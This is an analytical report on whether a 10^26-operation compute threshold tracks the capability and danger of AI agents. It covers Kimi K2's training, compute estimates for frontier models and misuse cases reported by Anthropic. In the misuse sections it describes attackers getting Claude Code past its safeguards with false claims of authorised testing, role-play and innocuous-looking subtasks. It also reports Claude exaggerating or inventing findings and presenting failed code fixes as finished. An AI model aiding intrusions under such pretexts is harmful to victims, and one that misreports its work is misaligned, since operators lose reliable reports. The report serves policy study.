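K2 has almost the same design as V3 and was pretrained with slightly less compute, so comparing the two helps show what turns a model of this size into an agent.

Some of the improvement came from pretraining. Moonshot gave K2 384 experts, compared with V3's 256, and activated eight for each token. In its smaller experiments, activating one expert in eight took 1.69 times as much compute to reach the same prediction error as activating one in 48. The extra experts take up memory but don't add to the operation count. Moonshot also used Muon, a method of adjusting parameters that had helped models learn more from the same data in its earlier tests. Because high-quality text is scarce, Moonshot had a language model rewrite some of it in different styles. An early version of K2 answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly after ten passes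 over the original text, and 28.9% after one pass over ten rewritten versions.

Demonstrations of tool use are rare in ordinary text, so Moonshot manufactured them:

1. It collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub, all built to a common standard for connecting models to software, and had language models invent over 20,000 more, in fields from financial trading to robot control.
2. It generated thousands of agents by combining different instructions with different sets of tools, and wrote tasks for each. Every task came with a rubric that set out what counted as success.
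3. Language models played the users, each with their own way of talking, while a simulator played the tools. The simulator kept track of the effects of earlier actions and sometimes produced failures at random, so that the agent had to recover from them.
4. Another model graded each attempt against the rubric, and Moonshot kept only the successes.

This produced tens of thousands of examples for K2 to imitate. Simulated tools can behave differently from real ones, so for programming Moonshot used real environments that ran the code and its tests.

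Moonshot then trained K2 with reinforcement learning. It turned many GitHub issues and pull requests into practice tasks with automated tests. K2 attempted each task several times, and training reinforced what it did in the attempts that scored above the average for that task. Answers over a set length lost points. For work that couldn't be tested this way, such as creative writing, K2 judged its own answers against written criteria, and Moonshot kept adjusting that judgement using tasks with checkable results.

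Moonshot also dealt with the problem that had held DeepSeek back, using a system that could run more than 10,000 programming environments at once. The system paused unusually long attempts and resumed them in the next round so that they did not delay the rest. Moonshot has not published how much compute this stage used, but it would have had to use more than twice as much as pretraining to bring K2 to 10^25 operations.

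K2's advantage over V3 as an agent therefore came from better data, thousands of practice environments and the engineering to run them, with no increase in pretraining compute. Moonshot released both the finished model and the base model, which has had no post-training. But it did not report a test that isolates the effect of the tool training, so how much each change contributed is unknown. The large difference between K2's two scores in the table suggests that the tool training produced much of the gain.

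### Comparison with Claude, and harder tests

K2 came out nine months after the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored almost 17 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, with about a twelfth of the training compute that Epoch AI estimates for the Claude model. Even if Claude 3.5 Sonnet used only 10^25 operations, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, K2 used less than a third as much. Epoch AI finds that better methods and data cut the compute needed to reach a given ability by a factor of about three each year. Anthropic finished training the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly 15 months before K2's release, so that trend accounts for a factor of about four. The rest of the difference may come from K2's specialised training or from an overestimate of Claude's compute.

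Without extended reasoning, K2 reached 65.8% in a single attempt, and 71.6% when Moonshot let it try several times and used another program to choose the best fix. K2 leads the older Claude models but trails Claude Sonnet 4, a contemporary, and the gap is wider on some less familiar tests. On Multi-SWE-bench, which sets similar repair problems in other programming languages, K2 solved 18.3% and Sonnet 4 solved 29.2%. On a test of writing code to reproduce AI research papers, K2 scored 27.8% and Sonnet 4 scored 43.3%. The two were nearly level on SWE-Lancer's freelance jobs, at 39.1% and 40.8%, and K2 was well ahead on a simulated telecoms help desk, at 65.8% to 45.2%. Moonshot made these measurements itself, but it had little reason to publish the unfavourable ones if they were wrong.

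Kimi, Moonshot's product site, shows K2 converting a web project from Python to Rust and then measuring the new version's speed. It also shows K2 developing a Minecraft game by running the tests, reading the logs and correcting the code until all the tests passed. Moonshot chose these demonstrations, so they show that K2 could sometimes finish long jobs, but not how often.

An outside test of Kimi K2's successor, K2.5, gives a better idea of reliability. *WildClawBench* (2026) ran K2.5 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent scaffold, where it averaged 37% on ten office-style tasks. It scored 83% on compiling a biography from Wikipedia and zero on three other tasks, including scheduling a calendar. In one of the failures it made 117 tool calls over 15 minutes. It scored 100% on getting an image-recognition model to run and zero on debugging the same software. Each result comes from a single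 run, so the individual scores mean little, but they vary widely between tasks.

Zhipu's GLM-4.5 is close to K2 in both compute and coding score. That a second company reached about the same level at the same time shows that K2's result was not a fluke. Zhipu also reports 37.5% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, and 26.4% on BrowseComp, which requires an agent to find obscure facts on the web, compared with 18.8% for Claude Opus 4.

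OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to browse the web, run Python and call other programs, and let users choose how long it reasons. Without further training, that choice raised the share of SWE-bench Verified it solved from 47.9% at the low setting to 52.6% at medium and 62.4% at high. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 60.7% at high with almost ten times fewer training chip-hours. At Meta's speed, those chip-hours amount to about 3 × 10^23 operations, less than a three-hundredth of the 10^26 threshold. The smaller model runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

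On Aider Polyglot, another test of editing code, gpt-oss-20b scored 34.2% and gpt-oss-120b 44.4%, below DeepSeek-V3's 49.6% and K2's 60.0%. The developers ran the test separately, so the scores may not be exactly comparable. Still, the gpt-oss models beat V3 by about 20 points on one coding benchmark and lost to it on this one, so their abilities are probably narrower than their best scores imply. They are evidence that very little compute can produce a capable bug-fixing agent, and weaker evidence of general ability.

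### Learning from larger models

Each total counts only the operations used to train that model, so a distilled model's total excludes the operations used to train its teacher model. If Moonshot could build K2 only because another company had already trained a much larger model, 3.0 × 10^24 operations understates the computation K2 required.

Writing the examples takes little compute. R1's main set contained about 805,000 worked examples, averaging 5,355 tokens each. A model of V3's size could write them with about 3 × 10^20 operations. If DeepSeek had discarded 99 drafts for each one it kept, the total would still be only 1% of V3's training compute. Training the teacher takes far more compute, but many students can share one teacher, so there is no obvious way to divide its compute among them. As with o4-mini, the effect of a compute cap depends on whether it would have blocked the teacher.

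The models known to have generated training examples for DeepSeek-V3 took relatively little compute to train. DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to write V3's reasoning examples and an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to write most of the others. When DeepSeek added R1's examples to V2.5's training, V2.5's score rose from 74.6% to 83.2% on a mathematics test and from 31.1% to 37.4% on a programming test. V2.5 was developed from DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10^24 operations to train. Adding that to the total for V3 and the upper limit for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning gives about 4.4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the European threshold.

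V3 may also have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers written by those models, though DeepSeek denies adding such text on purpose during pretraining. Adding all of the training compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25 operations) and GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25) to V3's own gives a total of 6.2 × 10^25. That is below the 10^26 threshold but far above 10^25, so the objection is a serious one for anyone who cites V3 to show what developers could have built under a 10^25 cap.

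The origins of K2 and GLM-4.5 are harder to trace. Moonshot says its earlier model, Kimi K1.5, and other in-house models produced many example answers, but it does not name the models that simulated users, graded attempts or rewrote the pretraining text. Zhipu trained separate versions of GLM-4.5 for reasoning, agent work and chat, then combined them by training a single model on their outputs. It also used unnamed "existing LLMs" to generate tool-use demonstrations. Both companies released their models in July 2025, by which time public models trained with near or above 10^26 operations could have served as teachers. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that the developers of K2, Qwen3 and several similar models rely mainly on synthetic data for agent training and have not released it, so outsiders cannot check where it came from.

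OpenAI had larger models when it trained gpt-oss-120b. It says it used reinforcement learning techniques similar to those for o3, but doesn't say whether o3 or any other model wrote training examples. OpenAI probably trained o3 with less than 10^26 operations too.

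## Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4, the models near or above the line

Four models released in 2025 help test whether training compute is a good guide to what an agent can do. If it is, models trained with more than 10^26 operations should have been the best agents of their time. xAI released Grok 3 in February and Grok 4 in July, and almost certainly trained both above the threshold. OpenAI probably crossed it with GPT-4.5, also released in February, and Anthropic may have crossed it with Claude Opus 4, released in May.

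### Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI disclosed no parameter count, training data or training methods for Grok 3, as *Grok 3 Scales Up* notes, so the formula C ≈ 6ND is no help. The company was more open about its hardware. Before the release, Musk said that pretraining had taken ten times as much compute as Grok 2 and used 100,000 H100 chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI estimates Grok 2's training compute at 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put Grok 3 at about 3 × 10^26. Musk also said that xAI's new cluster might be closer to 15 times as powerful as the old one. Fifteen times Grok 2 is 4.5 × 10^26, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 of 4.6 × 10^26.

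R&D World, which reported that remark, also gives a figure of about 200 million GPU-hours, more than six times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. At the speed Meta's chips achieved, that would amount to 2.9 × 10^26 operations. To reach Epoch AI's figure, xAI would have needed 65% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, which is above the usual range, or about 32% in 8-bit. Epoch AI labels its estimate "high-precision", which seems too strong for a number that could easily be a third too high. Grok 3 still clearly exceeded the threshold. To stay below 10^26 operations over that many hours, its chips would have had to average only 14% of their top 16-bit speed.

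Grok 3 was the first model above 10^26 in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It based the estimate on what was known about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, and it warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. At 40% utilisation, those hours give 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic or 7.0 × 10^26 in 8-bit. The usual figure is between the two, at about 5 × 10^26. Some people have suggested that xAI reached 10^27, a claim Transformer calls dubious.

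Many observers think xAI made Grok 4 by adding a lot of reinforcement learning to Grok 3's base model, though the company has not confirmed it. If they are right, the two models share one very large pretraining run, and Epoch AI's projections would count them as a single model.

### Two estimates for GPT-4.5

OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model but did not say how much compute it used. Epoch AI has published two sets of figures that point to different sides of the threshold. Its list of large models gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, estimated from benchmark scores. Its study of OpenAI's 2024 spending instead estimates the size of the cluster and the length of the run, which convert into compute as follows:

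C = chips × days × 86,400 × top speed × utilisation

The low and high columns below use Epoch AI's 10th and 90th percentiles for the number of chips and days, and the middle column uses the geometric mean of each pair. All three columns use the H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic and assume 35% utilisation.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
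| Chip-seconds | 3.1 × 10^11 | 6.6 × 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 4.9 × 10^26 |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $170 million | $370 million | $790 million |

Even the low estimate is slightly above the threshold, and it assumes both a small cluster and a short run, which is less likely than either alone. At 30% utilisation, it would fall to 9.2 × 10^25. A total of 6.4 × 10^25 would require 21% utilisation in the low estimate and about 10% in the middle one.

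The hardware estimate deserves more weight than the benchmark estimate. Epoch AI based its cost study on the number of chips and training days because it had more evidence about those than about the number of operations used to train GPT-4.5. The benchmark method also had to extrapolate. The largest model in its published accuracy test was Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the test doesn't show how well the method works above 10^26.

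Epoch AI warns that estimating training compute from a model's scores can be circular. If OpenAI used an enormous amount of compute and got a mediocre model, this method would suggest a mid-sized training run.

Other evidence also favors the higher figure, though none of it is strong. Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million or so, whereas 6.4 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $90 million at Meta's speed and $2 an hour. That expectation may rest on the same cluster estimate, so it is not independent support. OpenAI also had enough chips, since Epoch AI estimates that its total computing power grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) ends by saying that new abilities come with "every new order of magnitude of compute", which hints at a run about ten times the size of GPT-4's, or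 2 × 10^26.

GPT-4.5 probably crossed the 10^26 threshold, but the evidence is much weaker than for Grok 3. The weak point is the link between the model and a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. Epoch AI based its cluster size on satellite images of the site and another party's estimate, and it describes its dates for the training run only as "likely". If OpenAI used half the site, or lost weeks to failed runs, the training compute could fall below the threshold.

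### Claude Opus 4

Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Claude Opus 4 was trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. It reasons that Opus 4 is larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Anthropic almost certainly used more compute to train it, perhaps as much as xAI and OpenAI used for their biggest models. Epoch AI gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The geometric midpoint of that range is exactly 10^26, so Opus 4 is about as likely to have crossed the threshold as not.

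Anthropic told Ethan Mollick that its future models would be "much bigger" than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which slightly supports the upper half of the range. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* took this as unintended confirmation that the next models would use about ten times the compute, but Anthropic gave no multiple. Three times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated compute would just reach 10^26.

### Results as agents

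The table compares these models with smaller ones released at about the same time. All the time horizons come from METR's older set of tasks, and some differ from the estimates above.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | SWE-bench Verified | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 62.3% | 56 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Probably 1 to 5 × 10^26 | 38.0% | About 30 minutes |
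| o3 | April 2025 | Probably below 10^26 | 69.1% | About 90 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 5.0 × 10^25 (speculative) | 72.7% | About 65 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 (speculative) | 72.5% | 80 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | – | 110 minutes |

Grok 3 is missing from this comparison because there is so little data on its performance as an agent. xAI's launch comparisons covered mathematics, science and coding. METR, which does not try to measure every notable model, published a time horizon for Grok 4 but not for Grok 3. Grok 3 was the largest known training run of early 2025, but it therefore provides almost no evidence on whether more compute makes better agents.

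GPT-4.5 came out three days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It used perhaps seven times the training compute but solved far fewer of the software problems and had about half the time horizon. It also scored 11 points below the previous October's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, informally called Claude 3.6 Sonnet. This fits Josh You's account that OpenAI was dismayed by how GPT-4.5 compared with that model. In *On GPT-4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz advised users not to use it for writing code.

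OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model" and places it below o1, o3-mini and deep research, OpenAI's web research agent, on most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. One of these tests covers tasks that an agent would need to complete to acquire resources and run copies of AI models, such as setting up a server for an open-weight model. GPT-4.5 scored 40% on it, and deep research scored 78%. Given 12 attempts at each hacking challenge, GPT-4.5 solved 53% of those at high-school level, 16% at college level and 2% at professional level. OpenAI rated its risk as low for cybersecurity and autonomy.

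The time horizon in the GPT-4.5 system card is rough. METR had an earlier version of the model for seven days and ran what the card describes as quick experiments, using a scaffold designed for o1. GPT-4.5 might have scored somewhat higher with a scaffold built for it.

The extra compute did improve some results. GPT-4.5 solved 32.6% of SWE-Lancer's freelance jobs, three times as many as o3-mini, although o3-mini scored far higher on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4.5 answered 78% of a set of factual questions about people correctly, compared with 55% for o1 and 28% for GPT-4o. In a game where one model has to trick another into saying a code word, it won 72% of the time, the best result of any model OpenAI tested. A regulator worried about manipulation might have found that result more concerning than GPT-4.5's software scores.

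Grok 4 is the best candidate for a leading agent produced by a very large training run. When METR added it in July 2025, its time horizon was the longest METR had measured, about 20 minutes longer than o3's. But METR's estimates have wide error ranges, and at 80% reliability o3 and Claude Opus 4 were both ahead of it, with horizons of about 20 minutes. GPT-5 took the lead on both measures within three weeks. Epoch AI's comparison with GPT-4 suggests that o3 used at most about 6 × 10^25 operations. If o3 used that much and Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26, xAI used about eight times as much compute for an uncertain lead.

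xAI's approach may be part of the explanation. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that the company had tried to "brute force" its way to a result. "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy," he said. Comparisons between Grok and its rivals therefore mix the effects of compute and better methods, as do comparisons between GPT-4.5 and the Claude models.

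Comparing Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 avoids some of this problem, because Anthropic released both on the same day. They were level on SWE-bench Verified and about 15 minutes apart on METR's tasks, which is within the margin of error. If Epoch AI's central guesses are right, tripling the compute made no clear difference to either score. However, if Opus 4's compute was at the bottom of its range, Anthropic may have trained both models with about the same amount, and the comparison would not show the effect of compute. SWE-bench Verified was also becoming too easy to separate strong models, so Opus 4 may have had advantages that these two tests missed.

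### The missing reasoning training

A difference in post-training seriously confounds the comparison between GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reason at length before answering. OpenAI used older methods for GPT-4.5, training it to imitate examples of good answers and applying reinforcement learning from people's ratings of its responses. OpenAI said the model "doesn't think before it responds". GPT-4.5's low agent scores could therefore reflect the lack of reasoning training rather than a failure of the extra pretraining.

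GPT-4o is a fairer comparison for GPT-4.5, since OpenAI describes their post-training methods as similar. By the middle estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, OpenAI used about six times as much for it as for GPT-4o.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
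| Science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every row, so the larger run produced a better model. But it gained only seven points on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic gained more than twice as much by upgrading Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably through post-training alone. Some of GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4o may also have come from better data and newer methods, such as the techniques OpenAI developed for training it on data derived from smaller models.

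Nobody outside OpenAI has seen GPT-4.5 with the reasoning training that o3 received. It might have been a much stronger agent than o3, because reasoning training usually works better on a better base model. Epoch AI attributes the absence of such a model to limited time and experimental compute, and does not suggest that the combination would have failed. The evidence from GPT-4.5 therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that a developer could cross 10^26 through pretraining and still have a mediocre agent. It gives no reason to think that a large model with good post-training would be equally harmless.

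Cost was another obstacle. An agent may call its model dozens or hundreds of times for one task, so an agent built on an expensive model is expensive to run. On launch day, OpenAI said it was unsure whether it would keep offering GPT-4.5 to outside developers in the long term, because of the computing power the model needed.

### Whether anyone had to report these runs

All four models came out after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. But the order covered training as well as release, and developers train models months before releasing them.

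By Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 from May to September 2024, while the order was in force. On the middle estimate, the run passed 10^26 operations after about 53 days, in late June or July. Around the same time, California Assembly staff described that threshold as far above any existing model.

xAI also did most of Grok 3's training under the order. Its Memphis cluster, Colossus, was in the news by early September 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported local alarm about its demand for water and electricity. Grok 3 came out four weeks after the revocation. Even if xAI had used 200,000 chips for all of those four weeks, at Meta's speed they would have performed only 1.9 × 10^26 operations. On Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for the whole run, at least 2.7 × 10^26 must have come earlier.

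Colossus may also have triggered the order's separate threshold for computing clusters. Its first 100,000 chips had a combined top speed of 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, just under the limit of 10^20. In 8-bit arithmetic they were twice as fast, which put them over the limit, and the order did not specify which number format to use. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* reports that the company later doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in 92 days, which put it over the limit in either format.

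Companies probably crossed the order's threshold for models at least twice while it was in force. It is unclear whether they told the government. On January 26, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning models covered by the order. OpenAI could have declared GPT-4.5 in its answers if it had already planned the run, but the bureau has not published them. The law behind the survey, the Defense Production Act, forbids disclosure unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense.

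In September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, a company would have had to declare any run above 10^26 operations that it planned for the next six months, then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The proposal also counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training. Under this schedule, OpenAI would have had to declare a run starting in May 2024 by April 15 at the latest. But the Biden administration never issued a final rule, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*

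The proposal contains the nearest thing to a public count. The bureau estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and said that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". GPT-4.5 had probably passed 10^26 by then, but it was months from release and so not yet in use. The estimate cannot show whether OpenAI had reported GPT-4.5, because the range starts at zero and combines models with clusters.

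The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) reports that the reporting requirement was in effect until the order was revoked, and that little is publicly known about how the confidential exchanges worked. No public record confirms that any company reported a run above 10^26. The duty to share safety test results also ended before Grok 3 or GPT-4.5 came out, so the government could have learned of both runs without receiving test results for the finished models.

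In 2026 Trump signed his own order, which asks companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Tom's Hardware reports that a classified benchmark will determine which models the order covers.

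## Evidence of serious harm from models below the line

The people who set the 10^26 threshold wanted it to cover models that could help someone cause a catastrophe. An agent can be good at paid work without having that ability, so the capable agents trained below the threshold are evidence against it only if some of them were also dangerous.

### Useful agents and dangerous ones

The California bills set a high threshold for harm. According to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, SB 1047's "critical harms" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included the $500 million cyberattack already described.

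SB 53 instead refers to "catastrophic risk". Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) puts the minimum harm at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the damage must come from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of the ways listed in the law. Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting "Frontier" Model Developers* mentions expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a developer's loss of control over its model. The definition applies only to models above 10^26, so a smaller model could not pose a "catastrophic risk" under the law however much damage it did, but the figures are still useful for judging how serious a harm is.

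Agents are likely to help with computer crime well before they can help a novice with mass killing, partly because failures matter less in computer crime. A programmer can put up with a coding agent that fails half the time, because tests catch many of the failures and the agent can easily try again. Similarly, a hacker can attack 30 organisations and need only some of the attacks to succeed. Making a biological weapon takes many difficult steps, and one bad mistake, which a novice may not notice, can ruin the attempt. If a plan has 20 critical steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets all 20 right only 12% of the time.

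### The extortion campaign reported in August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, a coding agent launched in February 2025, to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Most ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. According to The Japan Times (2025), Anthropic called this use of a commercial AI tool "unprecedented".

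Claude Code searched for vulnerable systems, helped the criminal break into networks, sorted the stolen files and used victims' financial records to suggest a ransom. The criminal had falsely told it that the work was authorised security testing. Anthropic does not estimate the agent's share of the work, count the successful intrusions or report how many victims paid. In an interview quoted by OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, however, Anthropic wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in this case. Both descriptions can be true if the agent took part in every stage while a person directed it, but that is less autonomy than Klein implied.

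If each of the 17 organisations had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 2% of SB 1047's $500 million figure for a cyberattack. The average victim would have had to lose about $29 million to reach that figure. Repairs and lawsuits can cost more than a ransom, and an attack on an emergency service can put lives at risk. But the criminal threatened to expose data and did not lock victims out of their computers, and Anthropic reports no deaths or injuries.

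Anthropic names the product but not the version of Claude behind it, and gives no figure for training compute. By that summer it was selling both Claude Sonnet 4, which was probably below the line, and Claude Opus 4, which was about equally likely to be above or below it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the model used in this case was below the line.

Two other cases in the same report have dates that point more clearly to models below the line. A Chinese hacking operation used Claude for nine months against targets in Vietnam and appears to have broken into major telecommunications providers and government databases. It must have begun by late November 2024, about six months before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and every Claude model on sale in that month was probably below the line. But the hackers used Claude mainly as an adviser and programmer, so the case provides little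 evidence about autonomous agents. In the other case, a British seller was offering ransomware for $400 to $1,200 by January 2025. Anthropic concluded that the seller could not have built it without Claude. If Claude helped with the first version, a model below the line was already helping an unskilled person sell working malware.

### The espionage campaign reported in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code in an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to the Chinese state and reports that investigators confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, or about one target in six if that means five.

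The group built a scaffold that split each operation into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the group claimed to be testing defences for real security companies. It mostly used standard open-source tools, so what was new was how much of the work the agent could carry from one stage to the next.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of the requests, but does not show how it calculated the figure. In its example of a single intrusion, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so Claude's share of the time would be at least 86%. But the share of work is a poor measure of how independent the agent was, because people chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided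 which data to take.

Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Programmers had the same problem when Claude 3.5 Sonnet submitted failed code fixes as finished.

Many security researchers were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. The Stack quotes a security consultant who called it "90% Flex 10% Value". *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) points out that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Without these, outsiders cannot use the findings or easily verify them. Murray also thought the low success rate might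 reflect Claude's unreliability.

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that others doubted the agent's autonomy. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. His objection is less convincing than the one about missing evidence. Claude Code refused when Murray asked it directly for a hacking program, but he notes that role-play has worked against such refusals since the first days of ChatGPT, and the attackers used it here. Anthropic had mixed incentives, because publishing the story promoted its model's skill but also exposed the failure of its safeguards.

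Anthropic reports no deaths and does not estimate the dollar value of the stolen information. Espionage can do serious harm without damaging property, so a dollar threshold may not fully reflect that harm. Even if the damage had been much greater, it would have been hard to call this an attack without meaningful human oversight, because of the human approvals. As with the extortion case, Anthropic does not give the model version or its training compute.

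### How the developers classified their models

Tests before release can find a dangerous ability before anyone misuses it, and the developer knows exactly which model it tested. Anthropic calls its baseline safeguards Level 2. It applies Level 3 when a model can significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction, or when Anthropic cannot rule that out.

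Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed at Level 2 partly because of trials in which participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of the model without its safeguards. Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, while Anthropic's staff averaged 27% and 57%. Anthropic calculated an improvement of about 2.1 times, below its acceptable limit of 2.8 times. The model helped roughly as much as the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not enough for a novice to write a workable plan. One person scored 91%, but every plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

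The hacking tests were a better guide to what happened later that year. Without special help, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all four challenges that involved attacking several connected machines. With a scaffold that handled the low-level steps, it stole all the target data from two of three simulated networks, each with 25 to 50 computers. Six months before it reported the extortion campaign, Anthropic described this result as a "foreshadowing" of the role such models might soon play, though it saw no immediate danger because the scaffold worked only in those simulations.

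Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model Anthropic put under Level 3 protections. The company had not determined that the model needed them and said it might remove them later. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, improved less and did not approach the Level 3 threshold.

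That contrast supports using compute as the threshold. The two models had nearly the same coding-agent scores, but the larger one was more worrying in biology. If Epoch AI's central guesses are right, the 10^26 line would have separated them correctly. One possible reason is that weapons work depends heavily on specialised knowledge, which larger training runs seem to improve. GPT-4.5, for example, was a mediocre agent but unusually good at recalling facts. However, Epoch AI's guesses are speculative, so the match could be a coincidence.

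ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, is evidence against relying on compute thresholds. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, a level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) took the label to mean that the model could give such help. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is more cautious. It says the company had no definitive evidence of that, but that its previous models were already "on the cusp" and several small improvements might together reach the High level. OpenAI has not published the agent's training compute, but it was probably below the line, because the agent belongs to the same family as o3, which was probably below it too.

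SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, found ChatGPT agent about as capable as o3 except on tasks where it could gather and combine information from many sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. Much of the added risk therefore seems to have come from better use of tools, which may require little extra training compute. Seven biosecurity experts rated ChatGPT agent's knowledge close to a specialist's, but found the model less reliable at carrying out tasks and thought its errors could set a semi-experienced person back by months. Its cybersecurity capability stayed below "High", and it could not complete a simulated attack on a small retailer's network unless OpenAI supplied part of the solution.

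| Model | Released | Developer's classification | Training compute relative to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Level 2 | Below, at about a third |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Level 2 | Probably below |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Level 3, as a precaution | Could be either side |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution | Unpublished, probably below |
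| GPT-5 | August 2025 | High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution | Uncertain, possibly below |

### Whether the line missed dangerous models

None of these cases reached the harms defined in SB 1047 or SB 53, so on one reading the line worked as intended. The agents below it were useful to programmers and to some criminals, but none of them is known to have contributed to mass casualties or hundreds of millions of dollars in damage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not help anyone reach a workable weapons plan, and both companies adopted their stricter classifications as precautions. Wiener had defended the 10^26 figure on the grounds that the models it exempted could not cause critical harm, and as far as anyone knows, that remained true through 2025.

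The lack of a catastrophe is limited evidence that these models are safe, because very few people attempt one and the developers' safeguards may have stopped some who did. The record also depends on companies looking for misuse and publishing what they find. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude. No company can monitor everyone who downloads Kimi K2 or gpt-oss-120b and runs it privately, so the absence of similar reports about those models offers little reassurance.

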